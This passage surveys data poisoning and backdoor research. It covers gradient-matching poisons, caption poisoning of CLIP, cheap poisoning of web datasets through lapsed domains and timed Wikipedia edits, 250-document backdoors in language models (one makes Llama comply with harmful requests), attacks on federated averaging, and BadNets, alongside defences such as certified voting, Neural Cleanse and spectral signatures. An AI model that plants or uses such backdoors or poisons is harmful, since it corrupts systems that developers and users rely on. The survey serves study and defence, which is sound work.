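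The attacker computes all this on one network already trained on clean data, but the victim's network starts from random weights and passes through many others, so the gradients are not guaranteed to stay aligned. In the experiments, their average alignment stayed positive throughout training, which was enough for the attack to work.

Victims also usually crop, shift and flip their training images at random, which can spoil a finely tuned poison. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded every time without these alterations and 32.5% of the time with them. When Geiping and colleagues applied similar random alterations while building the poisons, the success rate against altered training images rose to 91.25%.

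They then replaced gradient matching with the Poison Frogs objective and kept the rest of their method fixed. The table shows this comparison alongside the other main results for the two attacks.

| Attack | Victim | Poisoned images | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Inception-v3, last layer retrained | 1 of 1,801 (0.06%) | 100% |
| Feature collision with overlay | Small CIFAR-10 network, all layers retrained | 50 of 50,000 (0.1%) | about 60% |
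| Feature collision | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, from scratch | 1%, ε = 16 | 1.25% |
| Gradient matching | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, from scratch | 1%, ε = 16 | 90% |
| Gradient matching | ResNet-18, ImageNet, from scratch | 0.05%, ε = 8 | 80% |

On a shallower network with six layers, feature collision still worked 52.5% of the time and gradient matching 86.25%. The deeper network therefore seems to have been much harder to poison with the older method, feature collision, but gradient matching mostly removed that advantage. The shallower network was tested with twice the pixel budget, so depth may not account for the whole difference.

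The ImageNet attack altered about 640 of 1.28 million images and took less than four hours on a graphics processor. Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison, an earlier attack that simulates several of the victim's training steps, would have needed more than 500 days. The newer attack was less reliable against model designs that had not been used to build the poisons. In a test with ε = 8, poisons built on ResNet-18 worked 45% of the time against ResNet-18 and 8% of the time against VGG11. Building the poisons on six networks of three designs raised the success rate on VGG11 to 35%. The team also tested the attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose models they could not inspect. The attacker's label ranked first in one run out of five and in the top five in all five runs.

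### Outliers and clusters

The standard defence was data sanitisation, which removes unusual training examples before training. It rests on the idea that a poison has to differ from the clean data to have any effect. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five versions, each of which discarded the most unusual 5% of the examples in each class:

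- distance from the centre of the class
- distance from that centre along the line joining the two classes' centres
- loss under a model trained on all the data
- distance from the main patterns in the data
- distance from the fifth-nearest neighbour

None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried could evade these defences, because the attackers had not planned for any defence. The researchers then designed new attacks with defences in mind.

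The simplest trick is to put the poisons close together. A single poison far from the clean data has no near neighbours, so the nearest-neighbour test removes it. If the attacker puts six poisons in almost the same place, each has five close neighbours and looks normal. A cluster also defeats the loss test, because fitting six similar examples reduces the total training loss more than fitting one, so the model fits them and the loss on each is low. Clustering does little to limit what the attacker can achieve. Koh and colleagues proved that, for a two-class support vector machine and a fixed filter of a common type, an attacker can achieve any result possible with many different poisons by using copies of just two, one in each class.

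Clusters of poisoned examples do not get past the two tests based on class centres, because a few examples cannot move a centre very far. The attackers therefore searched for the most damaging examples that these tests would accept. By adding 3% poison, they raised the error of a linear spam filter from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%, despite the defences.

These were linear models, and the attacker knew both the clean training data and the test data. The poisoned emails were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any readable message. The attack evaded the automatic filters it was designed to evade, but a rise in error to 24% would be obvious to anyone with a trustworthy test set.

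*Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) introduced a filter for feature-collision poisons. A poisoned frog has the features of an aeroplane, so most of its nearest neighbours in feature space are aeroplanes, and the filter detects it because its label differs from theirs. Gradient matching does not need the features to collide. Geiping and colleagues found that their poisons were spread among the clean images in feature space, and filters did little better than guessing at detecting them.

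### Limiting what one example can do

Some defences limit the influence of every training example instead of trying to identify the poisoned ones. Differential privacy, originally a way to protect personal data, requires that adding or removing one example changes the probability of any training outcome by only a small factor. If that factor is 1.1, fifty examples can change the probability by a factor of up to 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, so the protection weakens quickly as the attacker adds more poison. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) confirmed in theory and in experiments that these learners resist a few poisoned examples but not a large number.

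The usual defense for deep networks adds noise to the gradients during training, which also makes it harder to learn from clean examples. Geiping and colleagues had to give up more than 20 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to reduce the success rate of the gradient matching attack to below 15%. They compared this with adversarial training, which also makes models more resistant to attack but less accurate.

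Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a way to get a proof. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the training examples into k separate groups. A fixed rule assigns each example to a group using only its own content, so adding an example does not move any other.
2. Train one network on each group.
3. Give a new image the label that most of the networks choose.

Adding or removing one training example affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 50 networks vote on a picture, with 30 votes for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 8 for other labels. Each addition or removal can at most turn one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which shrinks the lead by two. After nine, the vote is tied at 21. If the rule for ties favours "cat", the answer stands, but a tenth could change it. The certificate therefore covers (30 − 12)/2 = 9 added or removed examples, or 8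 if ties favour "dog". Altering an existing example counts as one removal and one addition, so a certificate of nine covers only four altered images.

Levine and Feizi report the number of changes that at least half of the test images can provably withstand while keeping the correct label:

| Data | Networks | Certified changes | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% |
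| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.20% |

Using more networks allows larger leads in the vote, but each network trains on fewer images. With 50 networks on CIFAR-10, each gets about 1,000 images, and individual networks are right only 56% of the time. The nine certified changes are 0.018% of the training set, while the gradient-matching attack on the same data altered 500 images, or 1%.

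The method gives a much stronger guarantee against attackers who can change only labels, because every network can then safely learn general features from all the images and use only its own group's labels. This version certified its predictions for half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 changed labels, with 89.02% clean accuracy. The stronger guarantee does not cover clean-label attacks, which alter the images instead.

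The basic guarantee does not depend on how the poison works. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect without poisoned training data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) raised the certified numbers by using each example in several networks in a structured way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones, whatever the defence. For a task that takes 1,000 examples, a set of 50,000 could tolerate about 50, give or take a constant factor. If the conjecture is right, voting is already close to the best possible defence, as long as the networks learn from as little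 data as possible.

### Captions that nobody checks

Clean-label poisoning was designed to get past human review. By 2021, some of the most capable image models were trained without such review, because their pictures and captions were collected automatically from the web. These models, the best known of which is OpenAI's CLIP, learn to match each image with its caption and can then label new images by comparing them with phrases such as "a photo of a dog".

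In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) returned to the crude attack, pairing the target image with several captions that described something else. When they added three such pairs to a collection of 3 million (0.0001% of the data), the model gave the target the attacker's chosen label, out of 1,000 possible, 40% of the time. In a collection of 15 million, 15 pairs worked 20% of the time. A backdoor, which has to work on any image that carries the trigger, succeeded about 50% of the time with 300 pairs, or 0.01% of the smaller collection.

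The poison fraction was 500 times smaller than in the ImageNet attack of 2020, but the poison was less subtle, since anyone who looked at the image-caption pairs could see that the captions were wrong. The reduction came mostly from a change in how people collected training data. Earlier clean-label backdoors typically needed to poison 1% of the training data, which for CLIP would have meant altering at least a million images.

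Carlini and Terzis also varied the amount of clean data. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong in models trained on 50,000 pairs and on 3 million, though the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, it began to weaken once the training set exceeded a million pairs. Larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters, worked on some with 5 million, and consistently worked on those with 30 million.

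### Buying part of a dataset

None of this showed that an attacker could get poison into a real dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to do it. One relies on the fact that many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses and captions, from which each user downloads the images. An attacker can buy listed domains whose registration has lapsed and choose what later users download from them. The price of about $60 for 0.01% of LAION-400M comes from this paper, and the same yearly sum would have bought at least that share of any of the ten datasets priced. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or 0.10% of the newer COYO-700M.

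Someone who buys a lapsed domain controls the pictures served from it but not the captions in the dataset, so the researchers chose image addresses whose captions already suited the attack. They replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. The model gave the targeted image the attacker's label 60% of the time. They also bought a few lapsed domains for each dataset, served no images from them and counted the requests. Over six months, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. A search of two datasets found no signs that anyone had already used this attack.

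Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because developers train on periodic snapshots and an attacker can predict when each article will be copied. Editors remove most vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit made just before the article is copied stays in the snapshot even if an editor reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated from past edits that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way. Their estimate does not account for measures such as account bans.

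After the researchers reported the attack through lapsed domains, six of the ten datasets published a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that changes if the file changes. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. The check completely prevents the attack, but it also rejects images that someone has merely resized or compressed. Of the 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. Three newer datasets that the researchers examined came out after the attack became public and still had no image hashes.

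For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested taking the snapshots in random order, or holding each one back while trusted editors correct it. Waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. They had no comparable fix for general crawls of the web, which supply most of the text for language models but have no editors and no trusted original to compare with.

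### A nearly constant number of documents

Studies of language models had usually assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1% of the text. If that were true, larger datasets would offer some protection. Souly and colleagues tested the assumption in 2025 and found that the gibberish backdoor took about 250 documents at every model size.

The researchers trained 72 models. Models of all four sizes were trained on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. For the two smaller sizes, the researchers also trained some models on half or twice as much data. They measured the backdoor's effect by comparing the perplexity of a model's output (roughly, how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the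 increase exceeded 200 at every size.

Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The poison fraction is 420,000 divided by the total number of training tokens, so it halves when that total doubles. The table compares this with the number of documents an attacker would need at a fixed 0.1%.

| Training text | Model size | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
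|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 600 million | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 40 billion tokens | 2 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 140 billion tokens | 7 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 260 billion tokens | 13 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |
| 10 trillion tokens | not tested | 0.000004% | 6 million |

The last row is an extrapolation that assumes 250 documents would still be enough with nearly forty times as much text as in the largest experiment.

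The success of other backdoors also depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. One made an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and the pattern held at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Another, planted during fine-tuning, made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them arrived in the same training step, perhaps because the model has to learn the behaviour over several steps.

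### Larger models and the limits of the count

The attack worked about equally well on models of the same size trained on half and twice the usual amount of data, which suggests that adding clean data does little to dilute the poison. Comparing models of the same size matters because a larger model might need fewer poisoned examples to learn the attack, which could cancel out any dilution.

Several studies of fine-tuning found that larger models are generally more vulnerable to poisoning. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many errors in a model with 3 billion parameters as in one with 770 million, and larger models needed fewer training steps to reach the same error rate. The paper suggests stopping training early as a possible defence. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models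 were more susceptible in most of the model families it tested, but Google's Gemma-2 showed the opposite.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and that the 250-document experiment does not show that so few documents could teach a leading model something as complex as stealing data. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents. They found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but they did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the safety training that commercial models receive.

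General damage also does not depend only on the number of poisoned documents. Halder and colleagues found that it follows a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, ε here is the poison fraction, and C and a depend on the model's size and the stage of training. If a were 1.5, for example, ten times as much clean data would reduce the damage from a fixed set of poisoned documents about 32-fold. They proved that a should normally equal 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with the poison fraction and training reaches its optimum, but the fitted values were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues suggest that the cause is rare examples with a large influence on the model, though for language models they present this as a hypothesis.

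Getting 250 documents into a training set may take far more than 250 attempts. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied an attacker who posts poisoned comments on ordinary web pages, and estimated that each comment has a 0.13% chance of reaching the final training data. At that rate, the attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents in. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and describes this as feasible with automated commenting. Many pages accept comments, and quality filters were no more likely to reject a page after it was poisoned. A campaign of that size would be much easier to notice on the web than in the training data.

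## Attacks hidden among honest updates in shared training, 2017 to 2026

A company that trains on poisoned web pages can at least inspect the pages. In shared training, the data stay with the participants, and the company sees only what they compute from the data. Google uses this method, known as federated learning, to train next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard on users' phones. Training goes in rounds:

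1. A server sends the model's current parameters to some or all of the participants.
2. Each participant uses its own data to compute an update, which proposes a change to every parameter.
3. The server averages the updates and changes the model accordingly.

Suppose two honest participants propose changing a parameter by 1.0 and 1.2, and a dishonest one sends −5.2. The average is −1, so the parameter moves the wrong way. The attacker can produce any average by multiplying the desired value by three and subtracting what the others sent, here −3 − 2.2 = −5.2. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that a single dishonest participant can control the average in this way with any number of participants, even if their updates are weighted differently, as long as the weights are fixed and nonzero.

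### Robust aggregation

The obvious remedy is to replace the average with a rule that resists extreme values. The coordinate-wise median sorts the proposed changes to each parameter and uses the middle one. For 1.0, 1.2 and −5.2, it gives 1.0. As long as fewer than half the workers are dishonest, the median stays within the range of the honest values.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which compares whole updates instead of single parameters. With n workers, at most f of them dishonest, it works as follows:

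1. For each update, compute the squared distance to every other update.
2. Add up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances. The sum is the update's score.
3. Use the update with the lowest score and discard all the others.

If five workers, at most one of them dishonest, send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −5.2, Krum scores each update by adding its squared distances to the two nearest others. It uses 1.0, which has the lowest score, 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, while −5.2 scores about 76. Krum ignores the largest distances because two attackers could otherwise cooperate, one sending an extreme update to shift the centre and the other sending an update at the new centre.

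Blanchard and colleagues proved that the update Krum chooses points, on average, in roughly the right direction if n is greater than 2f + 2 and the honest updates are close enough together. The second condition is hard to meet, since for 51 workers, 12 of them dishonest, their formula requires the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient to be less than about 1/23 of the gradient's length. Larger batches of training examples reduce this distance, but the gradient also shrinks as the model approaches an optimum.

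### Inside the honest spread

A combined update that falls within the range of the honest updates can still be harmful if those updates differ. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two dishonest ones, −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

Earlier defences assumed that an attacker had to send updates far from the honest ones. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) introduced an attack that exploits the differences between honest workers' updates. The dishonest workers first compute honest updates from their own data and use them to estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each parameter's updates. They then all send μ + zσ or μ − zσ, where z is small enough for the result to pass as ordinary variation.

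Suppose seven of ten workers are honest and send 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6. Their mean is 1.0 and their standard deviation is 0.4. The table compares a crude attack by the other three workers with one that shifts the mean by a single standard deviation.

| Each dishonest worker sends | Average | Median | Krum's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −2.3 | 0.7 | 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 (tied) |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

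The crude attack ruins the average, but Krum rejects it. Krum selects the hidden attack's update, which barely changes the average, because three identical updates near an honest one have very low scores. The median is the same under both attacks. Anyone who looked at the updates would notice the −10s, but the hidden attack's 0.6 is less unusual than the honest 0.4.

A shift of 0.4 matters because it recurs every round. Over 100 rounds, one honest worker's random errors mostly cancel and total about 4, while the shift adds up to 40. Late in training, when the honest mean might be only 0.2, the same shift makes Krum choose −0.2, and the model gets worse.

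To control the median, the attackers must form a majority together with honest workers whose values lie beyond their own. With 24 dishonest workers out of 50, they need two such honest workers. Baruch and colleagues calculated that the attackers could shift the mean by up to 1.75 standard deviations. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of the formula that looks for those two only among the 26 honest workers, which lowers the limit to about 1.4.

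Baruch and colleagues tested a shift of one standard deviation on CIFAR-10, with 51 workers, about 20% of them dishonest. Their seven-layer network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. They also tested the trimmed mean, which averages the values closest to the median, and Bulyan, which uses Krum to select a group of updates and then takes their trimmed mean.

| Rule | Relative loss of accuracy | Approximate accuracy left |
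|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The plain average did best because the honest 80% of workers diluted the shift, but a server can't safely use it because one crude update can ruin it. Krum lost a third of its accuracy with only 5% of workers dishonest. The same attack could also plant a backdoor with a shift of just 0.2 standard deviations.

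Özfatura and colleagues later confirmed that the shift does damage by accumulating over rounds. When they reversed its direction every round, the model trained normally.

### Momentum as a defence

All these rules use only the current round's updates. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that any such rule leaves an error of at least the order of δσ² on some training problems, however long training lasts, where δ is the share of dishonest workers and σ² is the variance of the honest gradients. They also found that Baruch and colleagues' attack substantially reduced the accuracy of ResNet-20, a stronger network, under every robust rule they tried without momentum.

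Their defence has each worker send a running average of its gradients, called its momentum:

mₜ = (1 − β) gₜ + β mₜ₋₁

Here gₜ is the worker's gradient in round t. With β = 0.9, the momentum averages over roughly the last ten gradients. Averaging cuts the variance of the honest workers' random errors at least tenfold but does not shrink a constant bias. In the ten-worker example, the standard deviation would fall from 0.4 to at most 0.13. A dishonest update 0.4 below the mean would then be more than three standard deviations away, so the attacker would have to use a much smaller shift to stay hidden.

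The server combines the updates by centred clipping. It starts from the previous round's result, pulls any update more than a distance τ from that result in to exactly τ, and then averages all the updates. An unusual honest worker therefore still has some influence, whereas Krum would usually discard its update.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, after T rounds with n workers, the average squared length of the true gradient is at most of the order of:

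√( (σ²/T) (1/n + δ) )

This bound falls to zero as T grows, so the attackers can slow training but cannot stop it from approaching a point where the gradient vanishes. The guarantee requires all workers to draw their data from the same distribution and the same workers to remain dishonest throughout. If attackers could change identities every round, past updates would not help identify the honest workers. The proof for centred clipping also covers at most 10% dishonest workers, although the method worked well in experiments with 20%.

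Steadier training on honest machines thus leaves this attacker less room to hide, which is evidence against the general rule that better benign training makes subtle attacks easier. Experiments by Baruch and colleagues also support this. When they shifted every worker's update by one standard deviation, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 20.9% on CIFAR-10 but only from 96.1% to 82.4% on MNIST. They attributed the smaller drop to MNIST being an easier task, on which honest workers soon agree.

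Momentum also helps attackers, because it makes the server's next update more predictable. Özfatura and colleagues designed an attack that starts from the previous round's result, the point around which the server clips, and adds a small change mostly at right angles to the direction of training. Clipping leaves the change alone because it is close to the centre. With five dishonest workers out of 25, the attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nearly 35%, even with β = 0.99, the setting that the defence's designers had recommended. The attackers knew the honest workers' data, which most real attackers would not. Özfatura and colleagues also proposed a defence that clips the updates in partly random groups and moves the centre after each group, so attackers can't predict where the centre will be. In their tests, this brought accuracy close to its level without an attack.

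### When participants have different data

People type different things on their phones, so even honest updates have differences that momentum can't average away. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, showed that these differences can make robust rules fail even without an attack. If about half the workers propose roughly +1 and the rest roughly −1, the right answer is near 0, but with an odd number of workers the median and Krum both return roughly +1 or −1.

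They also designed the mimic attack, in which all the dishonest workers copy one honest worker. The server can't filter out the copies by their content because they are identical to that worker's update, but that worker's data now count several times over. The table gives accuracy on MNIST with five dishonest workers out of 25.

| Rule | Same data | Different data | Different data, with bucketing |
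|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

One proposed remedy is bucketing, in which the server puts the updates into random groups and averages each group before applying the robust rule. This makes the inputs more alike, but one dishonest update contaminates its whole group, so with groups of two the dishonest share can double. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) instead averages each update with its nearest neighbours.

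No rule can remove the problem completely, because the server can't distinguish a strange update sent by a lying worker from one sent by an honest worker with unusual data. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this leaves a worst-case error of at least the order of δζ², where ζ² measures how much the honest workers' gradients differ because of their data.

They also proved that a large enough model can avoid this limit. If one set of parameters fits every honest worker's data, all the honest gradients shrink to zero as training approaches it, and dishonest updates become easier to spot. A model that fits the honest data better is therefore also easier to defend, though the proof requires the differences between workers to be small enough, given the share of attackers.

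### How many participants could an attacker control?

Most of these experiments assume that a fifth or more of the workers are dishonest. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that this is unrealistic for systems that train on phones. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control about 250 million phones to reach a 25% share.

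They estimated that an attacker could realistically corrupt the data on at most 0.1% of phones, or take over at most 0.01% and send arbitrary updates from them. Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000. Buying that many would cost $2.5 million at their figure of about $25 each, and the attacker would still have to break into the software, avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app. Someone with that much access could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware.

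Even plain averaging held up fairly well with so few participants compromised. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when 0.1% of participants sent updates computed from corrupted data, and to 82.9% when 0.01% sent arbitrary updates. The damage was limited mainly because the server uses only a small random sample of phones in each round. If it picks 50 and 0.01% of all phones are compromised, only about one round in 200 includes a compromised phone.

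A simple defence called norm bounding, which scales down any update above a fixed length, reduced the damage further. With this rule or a more elaborate one, attacks at a 1% share lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested whether damage would build up slowly by running the strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds at a 0.1% share. The trimmed mean and a version of Krum that averages several updates were unaffected, while accuracy under norm bounding fell by less than five points.

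This is strong evidence that general sabotage of very large phone networks is difficult, but the study did not test backdoors. It also assumed that the operator could keep out fake accounts, and two of its four authors worked at Google, which runs such a system. A single attacker makes up a larger share of a small group, such as 10% when one hospital in ten is dishonest. Shejwalkar and colleagues thought such an attack unlikely because these institutions have contracts with one another and professionally maintained software.

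Researchers still design defences for cases where a large share of participants is malicious. One such defence, *FedGuard* (2025), still includes the 2019 attack of Baruch and colleagues among its tests. New attacks on robust aggregation are also still appearing, such as *XFED* (2026), in which the dishonest participants do not collude.

Defences are also hard to compare. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed in *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that researchers usually test each defence in isolation against a few attacks, often in inconsistent conditions. The paper introduces a common benchmark with 15 attacks and 17 defences.

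Recent work extends the problem to language models trained on computers that belong to different people. In one arrangement, each computer, or worker, holds only some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next. A dishonest participant can corrupt these activations as well as the gradients. *SENTINEL* (2026) found the two kinds of attack equally threatening, although earlier research had neglected activations. Its defence keeps a moving average of what workers send and bans workers whose messages depart from it. It reliably detected most types of attack in tests on a language model with 600 million parameters, where two of the eight workers at each stage were malicious.

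An attacker could more plausibly control a quarter of the workers in a small volunteer project than in a network of a billion phones, but there is little practical experience with such projects. *Hail to the Thief* (2025), which studies attacks on shared reinforcement learning for language models, notes that only a few such systems exist and that people run them for testing.

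## Backdoors, from visible patches to undetectable changes, 2017 to 2026

An attacker who poisons web pages or joins shared training controls only a small part of the training process, but a supplier who trains a company's network, or offers a finished one for download, controls all of it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a dishonest supplier could return a network that passes the customer's tests but responds to a hidden signal.

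### A patch in the corner

Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits. The attack has four steps:

1. Copy a random share of the training images.
2. Brighten one pixel, or a small pattern of pixels, in the bottom right corner of each copy. This corner is always dark in ordinary digit images.
3. Give each copy the label the attacker wants.
4. Train the network on the originals and the copies together.

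In one version, the attacker's label was one higher than the true digit, so a patched 3 was labeled 4. The trained network misclassified 0.48% of clean digits, compared with 0.50% for an ordinary network, and gave more than 99% of patched digits the attacker's label. Some filters in its first layer seemed to detect only the patch. The attack was crude by later standards because the patched copies had wrong labels and made up about 10% of the training data.

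The team then attacked a network that classifies American traffic signs. They aimed to make it classify stop signs as speed-limit signs when the stop signs carried the trigger, a sticker about the size of a Post-it note.

| Sticker | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stop signs with sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
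| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The attack also worked outdoors when Gu and colleagues put a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Average accuracy on clean images hardly changed, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 12 percentage points in the bomb version. A customer with a trusted accuracy figure for each type of sign might have noticed that drop, but the digit networks showed no comparable drop.

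Ordinary validation cannot reveal the backdoor because the customer's test images do not contain the trigger. Guessing the trigger is also impractical. A black-and-white patch of 4 by 4 pixels has 65,536 possible designs and fits in 625 positions on a digit image, which makes about 41 million combinations. The customer also does not know the patch's size, or even whether the trigger is a patch.

Retraining for a new task did not remove the backdoor either. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored network on clean Swedish signs. Its accuracy was then 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the American trigger. An ordinary network retrained the same way reached 72.7% and 70.2%.

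### Searching for the trigger

A backdoor gives images of every kind a short route to one label. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, used this in 2019 to look for triggers in a finished network. For each label y, they search for the smallest pattern that turns clean images into that label:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

minimise over m and Δ: loss(f(x′), y) + λ Σm

Here x is a clean image, f is the network and Δ is a pattern of colours. The mask m holds a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel, which sets how much the pattern replaces the original colour. The sum of these numbers measures the size of the trigger. Wang and colleagues adjust the constant λ during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the clean images.

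They repeat the search for every label and check whether one of the triggers is abnormally small. The test statistic is the anomaly index:

|size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the trigger sizes from their median. Suppose a network has five labels and the searches return triggers of sizes 12, 60, 70, 75 and 80. The median is 70, the distances from it are 58, 10, 0, 5 and 10, and the MAD is 10. The smallest trigger has an index of 58/(1.48 × 10) = 3.9. Wang and colleagues treat a label as infected if its trigger is small and its index exceeds 2.

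In their main test, all six backdoored networks had an index above 3, and their clean versions were all below 2. In most cases, the search also recovered a pattern close to the real trigger. On the digit network, the attacker's white square covered 16 pixels, and the recovered pattern had a size of 12 and was in the same corner. In a network that recognises 1,283 people, the method flagged the infected label but also wrongly flagged 23 uninfected ones.

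The method assumes that one small, fixed pattern works on nearly every image and that most labels have no backdoor. Attackers could violate both assumptions.

### Triggers that vary with the input

*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) described an attack that placed a new random pattern at a random position in each poisoned image. In a more elaborate version, a second network, trained together with the classifier, generated the patterns. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored networks classified about 92% of clean images correctly, almost the same as an ordinary network, and gave nearly every image with a trigger the attacker's label. Salem and colleagues report that the attacks bypassed Neural Cleanse and several other defences.

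They attribute this to the defences' reliance on a fixed pattern in a fixed place. Their attack can also plant triggers for every label at once. This undermines the outlier test, because if all five labels in the example had triggers of about size 12, none would stand out.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that such searches miss backdoors triggered by a change in an image's style rather than by a pattern. A slight warp causes the same difficulty. It shifts parts of the image by small distances, so the change to each pixel depends on what was next to it, and no single m and Δ can reproduce the effect on every image.

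Dividing a trigger into parts was less effective at evading detection. In one attack on federated learning, each dishonest participant plants one piece, and the backdoor responds only to all the pieces together. According to *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), the best existing defences can still detect both these distributed triggers and composite triggers, which combine objects from several classes.

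Ma and colleagues evaded Neural Cleanse with a plain white square, the easiest kind of trigger to find. Their backdoor works only if the image also has some harmless feature. In face recognition, for example, the square might make the network mistake a person for an administrator only when the person is smiling. A search for one pattern that works on 99% of faces will not find the square, because it has no effect on faces that aren't smiling.

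None of the eleven defences tested, including Neural Cleanse, was robust to this attack. The researchers also trained an object detector that failed to detect people who wore a certain blue T-shirt in the rain. These triggers are as visible as the stickers of 2017. The attack is subtle only in that existing tests miss it, because they are designed for triggers that work on every image in a class.

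### Clusters inside the network

A defender who has the training data can look for the poisoned examples instead of the trigger. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, noticed that poisoned images are hard to separate from clean ones by their pixels but easy to separate by their features inside a trained network. Training strengthens any signal that predicts the label, and the trigger predicts it perfectly. Their method works as follows:

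1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each label, collect the features R(x) of its images and compute their average, R̄.
3. Find the direction v in which these features vary most.
4. Give each image the outlier score ((R(x) − R̄)·v)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images expected, and train a new network on the rest.

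Suppose a class contains 95 clean images, whose features average 0 along v, and 5 poisoned ones, whose features average 20. The average for the whole class is 1, so a typical clean image scores (0 − 1)² = 1 and a typical poisoned one scores (20 − 1)² = 361.

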